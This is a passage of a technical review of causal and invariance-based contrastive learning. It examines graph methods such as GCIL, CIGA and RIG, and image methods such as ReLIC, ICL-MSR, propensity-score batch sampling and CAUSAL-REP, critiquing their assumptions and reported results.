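If every paper has the same number, the frequency is 0. In the next two examples, +1 stands for genetics and −1 for robotics. If three genetics papers sit next to each other, followed by three robotics papers, two of the six edges join different topics, and the frequency is $8/12 \approx 0.67$. If the topics alternate around the ring, all six edges do, and the frequency is $24/12 = 2$, the highest possible value. For any pattern of +1s and −1s, on any graph, the frequency is twice the share of edges whose ends differ.

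More generally, one can write a graph as a weighted sum of basic patterns, each with its own frequency. The patterns are the eigenvectors of the graph's normalised Laplacian matrix, and the frequencies are its eigenvalues, which make up the graph's spectrum. Adding or deleting edges changes the weights of the patterns.

In *Revisiting Graph Contrastive Learning from the Perspective of Graph Spectrum*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) contrasted four graphs with versions rebuilt from only some of their frequencies. Accuracy was highest when the rebuilt graph kept the lowest frequencies, and it generally rose as they restored more of the high ones. They concluded that two views should differ more at high frequencies than at low ones. Since contrast favours what the views share, the encoder should then learn mainly the low frequencies.

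This explanation comes with a supporting theorem for GCNs without the usual nonlinear step. The theorem gives an upper bound on the score that training maximises, and the bound depends on how closely the two views agree at each frequency. This bound limits how well any encoder can do, but it does not determine which encoder training will find.

Liu and colleagues also compared nine existing augmentations on Cora, using a one-layer encoder. The three that fitted the rule best scored between 46.1 and 58.0, and the other six between 29.8 and 42.1. These three may instead have scored higher because they use diffusion or the distances between nodes, and so connect papers that are several links apart. A one-layer encoder cannot otherwise combine information over such distances.

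### How GCIL uses the frequencies

Liu and colleagues' rule concerns which views work well. Mo and colleagues add a causal interpretation in which low frequencies are causal content and high frequencies are non-causal, so changing the high frequencies counts as an intervention on $S$. The method depends at least on this assignment of frequencies being right. Whether an augmentation can be an intervention at all is a separate question.

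GCIL builds a second graph by adding and deleting edges,

$$A' = A + \Delta_+ - \Delta_-$$

and chooses the changes so that they affect high frequencies more than low ones. It then applies random augmentations to both $A$ and $A'$. The final views therefore still undergo the random changes that Mo and colleagues blame for mixing $C$ with $S$.

The encoder should now satisfy the condition that, given $C$, interventions on $S$ do not change the label. The same condition underlies ReLIC, Mitrovic and colleagues' method for images. Since training uses no labels, Mo and colleagues instead require the representation to stay the same in both views. This augmentation invariance implies the original condition only if the views differ in the right factors.

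GCIL's loss does not use negative pairs. Instead of comparing one node with others, it compares whole dimensions of the representation. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the lists of all nodes' values in dimension $i$ for the first and second view, each scaled to length 1, and let $s_i$ and $t_i$ be their standard deviations before scaling. The loss is

$$-w_1 \sum_i a_i^\top b_i + w_2 \sum_i \big(|s_i - \sigma| + |t_i - \sigma|\big) + w_3 \sum_{i \neq j} \big(\mathrm{Cov}(a_i, a_j)^2 + \mathrm{Cov}(b_i, b_j)^2\big)$$

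where $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are weights. The first term rewards each dimension for agreeing across the two views. The second pushes every dimension's standard deviation towards a chosen value $\sigma$, so that no dimension becomes constant. Mo and colleagues call these two terms the invariance objective. The third, the independence objective, penalises covariance between different dimensions.

Barlow Twins, the image method that von Kügelgen and colleagues tried on the Causal3DIdent scenes, has a similar loss without the causal derivation.

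### Results on standard benchmarks

Mo and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the frozen representations and measured Micro-F1, which here is the percentage of nodes classified correctly. On Cora, GCIL scored 84.4, with a standard deviation of 0.7. The best of the other self-supervised methods, CCA-SSG, which also compares dimensions rather than nodes, scored 83.6, with a standard deviation of 0.9. The difference amounts to eight of the 1,000 test papers.

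GCIL also led the self-supervised methods on three of the other four datasets, by 0.6 points on Citeseer and by 0.2 on both PubMed and Flickr. On Wiki-CS it trailed the best method by 0.1. On Flickr, all the self-supervised methods scored well below a GCN trained with labels, which reached 50.2 compared with GCIL's 43.0.

To find out what each part contributes, Mo and colleagues removed the parts one at a time:

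| Version of GCIL | Cora | Loss from removal | Wiki-CS | Loss from removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 84.4 | – | 78.6 | – |
| Without the spectral augmentation | 84.1 | 0.3 | 78.0 | 0.6 |
| Without the invariance objective | 80.5 | 3.9 | 63.6 | 15.0 |
| Without the independence objective | 57.8 | 26.6 | 51.4 | 27.2 |

They describe the invariance objective as the most important part, but in their table, removing the independence objective hurts performance far more. They may have swapped two rows of the table, or the text may be wrong. Either way, the spectral augmentation matters least. Without it, GCIL still beats CCA-SSG on Cora by 0.5 points, so most of its small lead there does not come from the simulated intervention.

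The large effect of the independence objective has a simple, non-causal explanation. Without this objective, all 512 dimensions can carry the same signal, such as one that separates genetics from everything else. Each dimension then agrees across views and has the right standard deviation, but the representation cannot distinguish seven topics. Mo and colleagues found strong correlations between dimensions on Wiki-CS when they removed the second and third terms of the loss. Decorrelation therefore seems to serve the same purpose as uniformity in InfoNCE.

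If the table is right, the version in its third row scored 80.5 on Cora even though it was not trained to match the two views. GRACE, which uses InfoNCE with random augmentations, scored 80.0. Much of the performance on Cora may therefore come from averaging the features of neighbouring papers, whatever the objective.

None of these experiments tests the causal claim directly. Mo and colleagues used standard splits and did not design a shift between the training and test nodes. If a non-causal pattern predicts the topic equally well in both sets, an encoder can rely on it without losing accuracy.

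### Does zero covariance remove confounding?

Mo and colleagues derive the independence objective from their SCM. Two causal variables $c_1$ and $c_2$ may have a common cause, called a confounder, which makes them correlated. Mo and colleagues argue that making the representation's dimensions independent removes the confounder's influence.

They first propose the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which with a suitable kernel is zero only when two variables are independent. To save memory, they then use a linear kernel, which reduces the criterion to squared covariance. Zero covariance is a much weaker condition than independence. For example, if $x$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and $y = x^2$, their covariance is zero even though $x$ determines $y$.

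One can also achieve zero covariance without removing any information. Suppose $c_1$ and $c_2$ each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The two numbers

$$c_1 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{c_2 - 0.8\,c_1}{0.6}$$

are uncorrelated, and together they determine $c_1$ and $c_2$ exactly. An invertible linear map of this kind exists for any representation in which no dimension is a linear combination of the others. A linear probe could use the new numbers exactly as well as the old ones. The confounder still influences both causes, and the second number is now a mixture of the two.

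If the true causes are correlated, no representation with uncorrelated dimensions can give each cause its own dimension. The independence objective therefore hinders the separation of causes that it seems to encourage.

It also does not exclude $S$. By assumption, $S$ has no causal relation to $C$, so if the two are uncorrelated, the encoder can store $S$ in a separate dimension without increasing the loss. Storing $S$ may even reduce the loss, which favors 512 dimensions that all vary and are all uncorrelated. If the causal content cannot fill them, anything else the views share will help. The encoder in von Kügelgen and colleagues' simulations likewise put style into its spare dimensions.

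### Does low frequency mean causal?

The formula for frequency can be used to examine this assumption. A two-topic label has a frequency of 0.4 if 80% of the links join papers on the same topic, and 1.6 if only 20% do. The second kind of graph is called heterophilic, and an example is a network of buyers and sellers in which most links join a buyer to a seller. The label in such a graph is a high-frequency pattern, so GCIL's augmentation would treat it as something to disrupt.

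*Augmentation-Free Graph Contrastive Learning* (Haonan Wang et al., 2022) provides some direct evidence of this problem. It found that common graph augmentations preserve low frequencies and disturb middle and high ones. It concludes that this helps contrastive learning when linked nodes tend to share a label and hinders it on heterophilic graphs. GCIL's augmentation strengthens this bias toward low frequencies by design.

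A low-frequency pattern can also be spurious. If researchers mostly cite colleagues in their own country, the authors' country is a low-frequency pattern in the citation graph. Country may correlate with topic in the training data because one country happens to specialise in genetics, but it does not cause a paper to be about genetics. GCIL would still preserve this pattern, because its frequency describes only how it varies across the graph, not whether it causes the label.

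SPAN, the method of Lin and colleagues, gets good results from a rule that conflicts with GCIL's. It looks for the edge changes that alter the spectrum most, at whatever frequency. In a preliminary test on Cora, concentrating the changes on edges between clusters of papers worked better than spreading the same number of changes at random. Low frequencies describe clusters, so on GCIL's assumption these changes risk damaging causal content.

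If opposite rules both help, the frequencies may not be responsible. Jian and colleagues tested this by comparing spectral methods with plain edge dropping. SpCo, the module that Liu and colleagues built from their rule, is the most relevant here because GCIL takes its augmentation from it. Combined with GRACE, the three augmentations gave these accuracies:

| Augmentation | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
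|---|---|---|---|
| Random edge dropping | 84.2 | 75.4 | 87.8 |
| SPAN | 82.8 | 67.8 | 85.1 |
| SpCo | 81.6 | 70.8 | 85.0 |

Edge dropping did not always score higher than SPAN. With MVGRL, another contrastive method, edge dropping scored 89.3 on the Photo dataset and SPAN scored 92.3. But edge dropping is far faster. On PubMed, it took 0.14 seconds per pass through the data, while calculating the spectrum took 26.4 seconds.

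Jian and colleagues also changed a very small share of the edges in the views SPAN produced, choosing changes that shifted the spectrum but left the graph nearly the same. Performance did not fall. They attribute this to the encoders, which work best with one or two layers and so use information only from each node's immediate surroundings, whereas the spectrum depends on the whole graph. GCIL's best encoders also had one or two layers.

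Averaging over neighbours may also explain why GCIL's performance drops so little without its spectral augmentation. In the ring of six papers, replacing each value with the average of itself and its two neighbours leaves a constant pattern unchanged but shrinks the alternating pattern to a third of its size. A GCN therefore weakens high frequencies before the loss has any effect.

Researchers still disagree about how to treat the spectrum. *Perfect Alignment May be Poisonous to Graph Contrastive Learning* (2023) argues for smoothing it, though not too drastically, while *SpeGCL* (2024) tries to make better use of the high frequencies. *Transferable Graph Condensation from the Causal Perspective* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses GCIL's assumption and loss to shrink large graphs into small training sets, and reports gains of up to 13.41% when models trained on those sets move to other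 tasks or domains. Such transfer is a harder test than a standard split, but the method has several other components, so the gains are not clear evidence that low frequencies are causal.

### Invariant subgraphs and shifted data

Another approach looks for causes in a part of the graph rather than in a band of frequencies. In a molecule, for example, a functional group might cause a property while the scaffold merely accompanies it. *Let Invariant Rationale Discovery Inspire Graph Contrastive Learning* (2022) applies this idea without labels, using a method called RGCL that tries to preserve the stable part of each graph. In results that Jian and colleagues collected, RGCL beat GraphCL, which alters graphs at random, by 0.3 to 0.9 points on all five benchmarks. These benchmarks weren't designed to include a distribution shift either.

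Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs*, did test their method, CIGA, on shifted data. CIGA classifies whole graphs and uses their labels in training. One network selects a subgraph $\hat G_c$ and a second predicts the label $Y$ from it. In its first version the objective is

$$\max I(\hat G_c; Y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat G_c \in \arg\max_{|\hat G_c| \le s_c} I(\hat G_c; \tilde G_c \mid Y)$$

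where $\tilde G_c$ is the subgraph selected from another graph with the same label, and $s_c$ limits the size. In practice a contrastive loss enforces the constraint, with graphs of the same class as positive pairs. Suppose one class of graphs contains a small house-shaped piece. Two graphs from this class share the house but may differ elsewhere, so the constraint favours selecting the house.

CIGA allows the spurious part of a graph to depend on either the causal part or the label. Chen, Zhang and colleagues prove that in both cases the solutions are optimal for the worst environment if the process that generates the graphs is invertible, every training environment supplies the same number of graphs, and causal features vary no more within a class than spurious ones do. The first version also requires every causal subgraph to have the same known size.

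In the artificial graphs used to test CIGA, a spurious structure accompanied each class during training. At the strongest bias, ordinary training reached 49.6% accuracy on the shifted test set, and the second version of CIGA reached 63.4%. CNC, which uses a contrastive loss without selecting a subgraph, reached 50.3%, so contrast alone did not produce CIGA's improvement. Ordinary training reached 88.7% when the data were shuffled to remove the shift.

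The gains were much smaller on three datasets of real drug molecules. CIGA raised the score, where random guessing gets 50, from 71.8 to 73.2, from 68.9 to 69.7 and from 66.7 to 67.8. Ordinary training scored about 85 on all three without the shift, so CIGA recovered at most about a tenth of the performance lost to the shift.

Halder, Dissanayake and Dutta (2025), in *Learning Invariant Graph Representations Through Redundant Information*, argue that CIGA's second objective can make it select the wrong subgraph. Instead of limiting the subgraph's size, this objective also rewards the rest of the graph for predicting the label, provided that the rest does not predict the label better than the selected subgraph does. But a spurious feature that is an effect of the label can predict it better than the cause does, as $X_2$ does in Arjovsky and colleagues' toy model. The correct division of the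 graph then violates the constraint, and the method may move spurious pieces into the selected subgraph. CIGA's assumption about how much the features vary is meant to exclude such cases, so the dispute is partly about how often that assumption holds.

Halder and colleagues compared the methods on artificial graphs, each made of a causal piece and a spurious piece. The first column shows how strongly each piece correlates with the label, and the others show accuracy in per cent.

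| Causal / spurious correlation | Ordinary training | CIGA | GALA | RIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 / 0.6 | 77.4 | 74.4 | 83.3 | 83.0 |
| 0.8 / 0.7 | 74.6 | 70.7 | 81.4 | 82.1 |
| 0.8 / 0.9 | 50.8 | 49.2 | 76.5 | 77.8 |
| 0.7 / 0.9 | 42.1 | 38.6 | 64.4 | 65.6 |

CIGA did worse than ordinary training in every row, even where the causal piece was the better predictor, although its results varied widely between runs. RIG, the paper's own method, still rewards the selected subgraph for everything it reveals about the label, but rewards the rest of the graph only for information about the label that the selected subgraph also contains. However, GALA, an earlier successor to CIGA, had already achieved most of the improvement. GALA trains an assistant model that tends to rely on shortcuts, then pairs graphs the assistant classifies correctly with graphs of the same class that it misclassifies.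 Such pairs are less likely to share the spurious piece.

In *GCIB*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) object more broadly to invariant learning on graphs, citing GCIL as an example. They question the patterns these methods find because the methods depend on prior assumptions about how spurious features and labels occur together. Their alternative splits each graph into a causal and a non-causal part and, during training, pairs causal parts with non-causal parts from other graphs. It still needs labels and a preset limit on the share of a graph that may count as causal. If the true causal part exceeds this limit, the method has to discard some of it.

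## What do objectives that enforce invariance add?

GCIL's causal condition comes from ReLIC, a method for images that Mitrovic and colleagues proposed in 2020. ReLIC adds a penalty to InfoNCE that grows when changing the augmentation changes the model's predictions. InfoNCE already rewards invariance through alignment, so it is not obvious what the penalty adds. Mitrovic and colleagues justify it with a causal argument, and claim that minimising the contrastive loss alone does not guarantee a representation that generalises.

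### From the causal graph to the training task

In ReLIC's causal graph, style is independent of content and does not affect the labels of later tasks, so intervening on style leaves the relation between content and label unchanged. ReLIC tries to learn a representation with the same property. This is hard because nobody can observe or set the style of a photograph, and the later tasks are unknown during training.

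Applying augmentation $a$ stands in for the intervention do($S = s_a$), so recolouring a cow counts as setting the style to a new colour. Mitrovic and colleagues note that choosing the augmentations implicitly decides which aspects of the data are style.

A refinement can stand in for the unknown tasks. Any task sorts a collection of photographs into groups, such as cows and camels. A second task refines the first if each of its groups lies within one of the first task's groups, as sorting by breed does. A task that refines both "cow or camel" and "grass or sand" needs at least four groups. Giving each photograph its own group refines every task on that collection, and this is the multiple-choice problem that InfoNCE already uses.

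Write $Y^R$ for the refined label and $Y_t$ for the label of a later task. Theorem 1 states that, for all styles $s$ and $s'$,

$$p^{do(s)}(Y^R \mid f(X)) = p^{do(s')}(Y^R \mid f(X)) \;\Rightarrow\; p^{do(s)}(Y_t \mid f(X)) = p^{do(s')}(Y_t \mid f(X))$$

The proof splits the later prediction into two steps:

$$p^{do(s)}(Y_t \mid f(X)) = \sum_r p(Y_t \mid Y^R = r)\; p^{do(s)}(Y^R = r \mid f(X))$$

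The left factor does not depend on style, because photograph 17 shows a cow whatever its colours. We assume the right factor does not depend on style either, so the sum is the same under every style.

The proof fails at the left factor for the breeder who needs coat colour. Recolouring the animal in photograph 17 changes the correct answer, so that factor depends on $s$. The theorem covers only tasks whose labels the augmentations do not change, which is again the assumption that the augmentations leave every causal factor unchanged.

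The theorem also does not guarantee a useful representation. An encoder that gives every photograph the same output satisfies the premise, since it gives each photograph the same probability under every style. Its relation to the later label is then invariant, but it cannot predict anything. The theorem by itself also guarantees nothing about a new photograph of a cow, because each group in the finest refinement is one photograph from the training collection.

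### The penalty

ReLIC alters photograph $i$ with augmentation $a$ and a set of $M$ candidate photographs, including $i$ itself, with augmentation $a'$. The probability it assigns to candidate $j$ is

$$p_i^{a,a'}(j) = \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i^{a}, z_j^{a'})/\tau)}{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i^{a}, z_m^{a'})/\tau)}$$

It then repeats the calculation with another pair of augmentations, $b$ and $b'$. For one photograph, the loss is essentially

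$$-\log p_i^{a,a'}(i) + \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_i^{a,a'} \,\|\, p_i^{b,b'}\big)$$

The left term is InfoNCE. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero only if they are the same. The weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the candidates are the photograph itself, another cow and a camel. With one pair of augmentations, the model gives them probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. With the other pair, it gives 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15. InfoNCE is 0.22 in both cases, because it depends only on the probability of the right answer, the photograph itself. The KL term is 0.11, because the model rates the photograph as more like the other cow with the first pair and more like the camel with the second. The penalty thus encourages the model to relate a photograph to all the others in the same way, however the program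 alters it.

### Is InfoNCE alone insufficient?

Theorem 1 gives a sufficient condition for invariance on later tasks, but InfoNCE can meet that condition without the penalty, so the theorem cannot show that InfoNCE needs it. If alignment is perfect, $z_i^a$ is the same for every augmentation $a$. The similarities, and the probabilities predicted from them, are then also the same across augmentations, so the KL term is zero.

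Wang and Isola show that an encoder with perfect alignment and perfect uniformity minimises InfoNCE when there are unlimited negatives. If such encoders exist, they are the only minimisers, and each has zero penalty. Adding the penalty therefore does not change the set of best encoders for any positive $\alpha$.

The penalty therefore does not prevent feature suppression. In the earlier example with two angles, an encoder that records only the hue and one that records only the direction a cow faces both have zero penalty. It also does not prevent spurious retention, since an encoder that stores the texture of the grass has zero penalty for doing so if no augmentation alters the texture. The penalty may even worsen loss by augmentation, because it pushes the encoder harder to remove the coat colour.

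In practice, training does not reach perfect alignment. The MoCo-v2 encoder that Ericsson and Gouk tested was far from invariant to the crops and blurring used in its own training. Engineers can use the penalty to encourage more invariance than InfoNCE produces in a finite run. The penalty changes how strongly the encoder ignores style, but the augmentations still determine what counts as style. The penalty also acts after the projection head, which Mitrovic and colleagues call the critic, so the representation $h$ may still hold some of what the penalty removes from $z$.

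Mitrovic and colleagues also give an argument for the penalty that does not depend on causation. Earlier theory on contrastive learning had to assume that the representations of each class lie close together. Mitrovic and colleagues prove that limiting the distance between views brings these representations together, provided enough photographs have overlapping views. Zhang and colleagues' theory of augmentation overlap uses the same idea. But Mitrovic and colleagues' proof treats the overlaps as random links between data points and does not refer to classes. If crops of bare grass link cows to camels, the penalty will also pull the representations of cows and camels together.

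### What ReLIC gained

The experiments on ImageNet used a ResNet-50 and SimCLR's augmentations. Mitrovic and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each frozen representation, using only clean ImageNet photographs, and tested it on two variants of the dataset. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet-C contains photographs damaged in 15 ways, including noise, blur and fog. The ImageNet-C score is a model's error on these photographs as a percentage of the error of AlexNet, an older network.

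They also compared ReLIC with BYOL, which uses no negative pairs and trains a network to predict the output of a slowly changing copy of itself.

| Training method | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ImageNet-R error (%) | ImageNet-C corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 69.3 | 81.7 | 87.5 |
| ReLIC | 70.3 | 77.4 | 76.4 |
| BYOL | 74.3 | 77.0 | 72.3 |
| ReLIC with BYOL's architecture | 74.8 | 76.2 | 70.8 |
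| Supervised | – | 63.9 | 76.7 |

ReLIC's lead over SimCLR is much larger on damaged photographs than on clean ones, as one would hope from a method that enforces invariance. But some of the 11-point gap on ImageNet-C may come from ReLIC's projection head rather than its invariance penalty. Mitrovic and colleagues tried different depths and widths for the head and settled on a four-layer network, larger than SimCLR's.

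The comparison with BYOL is fairer in this respect, because ReLIC used BYOL's architecture unchanged. ReLIC outperformed BYOL by 0.5 points on ImageNet, 0.8 on ImageNet-R and 1.5 on ImageNet-C. BYOL's loss is a distance between the outputs for two views, and Mitrovic and colleagues point out that it resembles one form of ReLIC's penalty. If BYOL already enforces agreement strongly, the penalty may add little.

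On ImageNet-C, ReLIC's average score is almost the same as the supervised network's, but the results differ by type of damage. ReLIC did better on snow, frost, fog, changes of contrast and three types of noise. It did worse on the other eight types, including all four types of blur. The augmentations probably explain part of this, since they distort contrast during training, and ReLIC scored 46.9 on contrast against the supervised network's 71 (lower is better). They cannot explain all of it, because the training recipe also included blur.

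On ImageNet-R, the supervised network's error rate was 13.5 points lower than ReLIC's, although it was trained without an invariance penalty. Labels seem to have helped more with drawings and sculptures than the penalty did.

Changing the augmentations also affected accuracy on clean photographs more than adding the penalty did. SwAV, which groups similar images into clusters, scored 70.1% with SimCLR's augmentations and 75.3% with stronger ones. ReLIC, which adds the penalty, improved on SimCLR by one point.

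Other tests found smaller differences between ReLIC and SimCLR. *Interventional Contrastive Learning with Meta Semantic Regularizer* (Qiang, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared the two methods on four collections of small photographs, and ReLIC led by 0.2 to 0.6 points. Mitrovic and colleagues added each loss to an agent that plays Atari games. The agent beat the human benchmark in 51 of 57 games with ReLIC and in 49 with SimCLR. Neither method had a projection head, so the head cannot account for this result.

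### Adjusting for the background

If the augmentations leave the background unchanged, enforcing invariance more strongly will not remove it. Qiang and colleagues therefore treat the background as a confounder of the two views and try to remove its influence through the loss, using a method called ICL-MSR.

They first experimented on COCO photographs that each contain a single object from one of 30 categories, using the area inside the object's bounding box as the foreground. They trained SimCLR and BYOL on either full photographs or foregrounds, then tested each encoder on both.

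Encoders did better on the kind of image they were trained on, whether full photographs or foregrounds. The best results came from training and testing on foregrounds. Qiang and colleagues conclude that the background helps in some settings and harms in others, which they take as evidence of confounding.

Most of the pattern fits a simpler explanation, that encoders work best on the kind of picture they were trained on. Purushwalkam and Gupta found the same with scenes and single objects. Only the consistently high score for foregrounds suggests that backgrounds do harm. But cropping a picture to the object's bounding box also enlarges and centres the object, using an annotator's knowledge of where it is, and this may have made the task easier.

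To remove the confounding, Qiang and colleagues use backdoor adjustment. This standard technique estimates a relation separately for each value of the confounder, for example on grass and on sand, and then averages the estimates according to how common each value is overall. With $x^+$ for one view, $y$ for the other and $Z_t$ for the $t$-th value of the confounder, the formula is

$$P(y \mid do(x^+)) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} P(y \mid x^+, Z_t)\, P(Z_t)$$

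ICL-MSR has no labels for grass and sand, so a small network produces $n$ lists of weights, usually six, for each photograph. Each list emphasises some channels of the representation and plays down others. The method multiplies the representation of one view by each list, calculates the probability of matching it to the other view, and takes the unweighted mean of these probabilities. It adds the negative logarithm of this mean to the ordinary contrastive loss.

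The network that produces the weights is trained to lower the contrastive loss that the encoder would have after one training step with them. A further term keeps the lists of weights different from one another.

This procedure doesn't ensure that any of the six lists represents a background. Both the cow and the meadow help match two views, so weights that lower the contrastive loss can emphasise either. Qiang and colleagues acknowledge that the views share both foreground and background information. The formula has the form of a backdoor adjustment, but it may not average over values of the confounder.

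The causal graph is also hard to reconcile with how contrastive learning works. It has an arrow from one view to the other, but a program makes both views from the same photograph, so editing one would not change the other. Everything the views share comes from the photograph, including the cow, so fully adjusting for their common causes would remove the cow along with the grass.

The most relevant evidence is a repeat of the COCO test. With the new loss, encoders trained on full photographs did about as well on foregrounds as on full photographs, which is what one would expect if they relied less on the background. The other experiments measured ordinary accuracy, which rose on ImageNet from 69.3% to 70.9% for SimCLR and from 74.3% to 75.4% for BYOL. These gains do not show that the encoder ignores backgrounds, because the background is a useful clue on an ordinary test set and ignoring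 it should, if anything, lower accuracy.

Qiang and colleagues also prove an error bound that tightens as the weight on the new term increases. The bound does not support the causal interpretation, because it does not distinguish foreground from background or include any measure of whether the augmentations preserve the label.

### Choosing batches in which the background is no clue

Another way to weaken a spurious factor is to fill each batch with photographs that share it, so that the factor no longer helps the model match two views of the same photograph. Qiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) build a sampling method on this idea in *On the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Self-Supervised Learning*.

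They treat one view of each photograph as the anchor, $x^{\text{label}}$, and the other view, $x^+$, as an input that the model must match to it. Each batch is then a small classification task with one class per photograph. They assume that

$$x^+ = F(s, x^{\text{label}}) + \epsilon$$

where $s$ is an unobserved spurious variable, such as the background, and $\epsilon$ is noise. The relation between $s$ and the anchor can differ from batch to batch, while $F$ stays the same. What they want are batches from a post-intervention distribution, in which the anchor and $s$ are independent:

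$$p(x^+, x^{\text{label}}, s) = p(x^+ \mid x^{\text{label}}, s)\, p(x^{\text{label}})\, p(s)$$

Let $\mathcal{D}$ be a set of environments that share $F$ but may link the anchor and $s$ in different ways. The loss in environment $e$ is the average of $-\log p_f(x^{\text{label}} \mid x^+)$. According to their main theorem, a model $f^*$ that minimises the loss on post-intervention batches also satisfies

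$$f^* = \arg\min_f \max_{e \in \mathcal{D}} \mathcal{L}^e(f)$$

In other words, no other model has a lower loss in its own worst environment.

A two-class example shows why this can be true. Suppose cows stand on grass and camels on sand 90% of the time. The ground is always clear, but the photographs are so blurred that the animal's apparent shape suggests the correct animal only 70% of the time. The table gives the average loss and, in brackets, the accuracy for three ways of identifying the animal.

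| What the model uses | Same relation as in training | Relation reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and ground, combined as well as possible in training | 0.29 (90%) | 1.84 (10%) |
| Shape only | 0.61 (70%) | 0.61 (70%) |
| Nothing (guessing) | 0.69 (50%) | 0.69 (50%) |

The model that uses the ground does much better while the relation holds, but much worse than guessing once the relation reverses. The model that uses only shape is less accurate in the familiar environment but has the lowest worst-case loss. The proof likewise shows that a model trained on independent batches never does worse than guessing in any environment, but it assumes that every model trained on dependent batches does worse than guessing in at least one.

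That assumption requires a very diverse set of environments. The proof also requires that all anchors be equally common, and that $x^+$ give separate evidence about the anchor and about $s$. Photographs may not meet the last condition. A dark patch could be a black cow or deep shade, and learning that the animal stood in the shade makes a black cow less likely. The anchor and $s$ are then dependent given the picture, and the proof does not apply. Even when the proof applies, it covers only matching views of photographs, not whether the encoder can later tell cows from camels.

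The sampling method has to estimate $s$ because it is unobserved. First, a model similar to a variational autoencoder learns to reconstruct $x^+$ from the anchor and a vector that represents $s$. Qiang and colleagues assume that this vector, given the anchor, follows a distribution from the exponential family, which includes the normal distribution. They prove that, under further conditions, the data determine the model's parameters up to a linear transformation and a shift. But they say they have not proved that the model identifies the spurious variable itself.

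The method then matches pairs of views by propensity score, a tool from studies of medical treatments. Researchers who cannot assign treatments at random often compare patients who had the same probability of receiving one, and this probability is the propensity score. Here the score is a list of probabilities, one for each anchor in the training data, given the estimated $s$. The program picks a pair of views at random and fills the batch with the pairs whose scores are closest to that pair's score. If all the scores in a batch match exactly, the batch behaves like a sample from the post-intervention distribution, but with real photographs the matches will usually be approximate.

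Results improved on every test of distribution shift, but some remained very poor. Waterbirds contains pictures of water birds and land birds, mostly on matching backgrounds during training. Accuracy for the group on which SimCLR did worst rose from 19.2% to 24.9%, though guessing between the two classes would score 50%. On ColoredMNIST, where the colours of some handwritten digits change meaning between training and test, accuracy rose from 12.7% to 23.5%, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten digits. Gains on OfficeHome, which contains pictures of household objects in four styles, ranged from 1.4 to 6.8 points.

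Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs also rose, from 70.5% to 73.7% for SimCLR. This gain does not follow from the theorem, since in the example above, protecting against the worst case reduces performance in familiar conditions. Qiang and colleagues ruled out one alternative explanation, that the extra network had simply supplied better features. Starting SimCLR from that network's weights gave 68.7%, slightly less than starting from scratch.

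Another explanation is that batches of similar photographs contain harder negatives. Robinson and colleagues had already found, without estimating any spurious variable, that harder negatives change which features an encoder learns. None of the tables compares the new sampling method with ordinary hard negative sampling. That comparison would also help assess a risk raised by Robinson and colleagues' second proposition. If the estimated $s$ includes the animal's shape, the program will fill batches with animals of the same shape, and the encoder may learn to ignore shape.

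ReLICv2, a 2022 successor to ReLIC, scored 72.2% in the ImageNet table, above SimCLR's 70.5% but below SwAV's 75.3%. These figures come from Qiang and colleagues, not ReLICv2's developers, so they may reflect differences in training.

### Looking for necessary and sufficient causes

Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, do without invariance altogether. Their method, CAUSAL-REP, looks for features that are necessary and sufficient causes of the label. Let $Y(Z=z)$ be the label that an image would have if we forced feature $Z$ to take the value $z$. The probability that $Z=z$ is both necessary and sufficient for the label $y$ is

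$$P\big(Y(Z=z)=y,\; Y(Z\neq z)\neq y\big) \;\ge\; P(y \mid do(Z=z)) - P(y \mid do(Z\neq z))$$

In the photographs where 80% of cows and 20% of camels stand on grass, grass predicts the animal well. But if we put every animal on grass, or every animal on sand, half of them would still be cows, so the right-hand side is zero and grass does not count as a useful feature.

CAUSAL-REP has to estimate these interventions from ordinary images. It assumes that a hidden common cause, such as the overall design of a picture, makes the pixels correlate, and it estimates this cause from the pixels with a model such as a variational autoencoder. It then measures how the label changes with the feature among images with the same hidden cause. This works only if the pixels reveal the hidden cause and the feature still varies among images that share it. If every cow stood on grass and every camel on sand,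 the method would keep neither the animal nor the ground, as Wang and Jordan acknowledge.

In the version without labels, each photograph is again its own class. Wang and Jordan argue that contrastive learning may keep a spurious feature such as colour when no augmentation varies it, whereas CAUSAL-REP would not. In their test on handwritten digits with misleading colours and shifts, CAUSAL-REP was more accurate than contrastive learning under distribution shift.

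It is less clear why this should hold for photographs in general. The grass in photograph 17 helps to identify photograph 17, so it is not obviously spurious for that task. CAUSAL-REP penalises any feature that the hidden cause predicts too well, which may be the grass but could also be the shape of the cow.

### Do the failures of invariant risk minimisation carry over?

Invariant risk minimisation requires one classifier to be optimal in all training environments. With too few environments, it can accept spurious features even when each spurious feature's relation to the label changes between environments.

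For example, let $y$ be 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and let two background features measure how green the ground is and how much fencing is visible. In each environment, the features vary independently around a mean of $y\mu$, with a standard deviation of 1. Let $\mu$ be $(1, 3)$ in one environment and $(3, 1)$ in the other. Each feature predicts the animal differently in the two environments, but their sum has a mean of $4y$ and the same spread in both. One classifier based on the sum is right 99.8% of the time in both, so the sum passes the test. In a third environment where $\mu$ is $(-2, -2)$, the same classifier is right 0.2% of the time.

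More generally, suppose there are $d$ background features and $E$ environments with means $\mu_1, \ldots, \mu_E$. A weighted sum with weights $w$ passes if

$$w^\top \mu_1 = w^\top \mu_2 = \cdots = w^\top \mu_E \neq 0$$

If the means are linearly independent, which requires $E \le d$, such weights always exist. Photographs have many background features, so a few environments give little protection.

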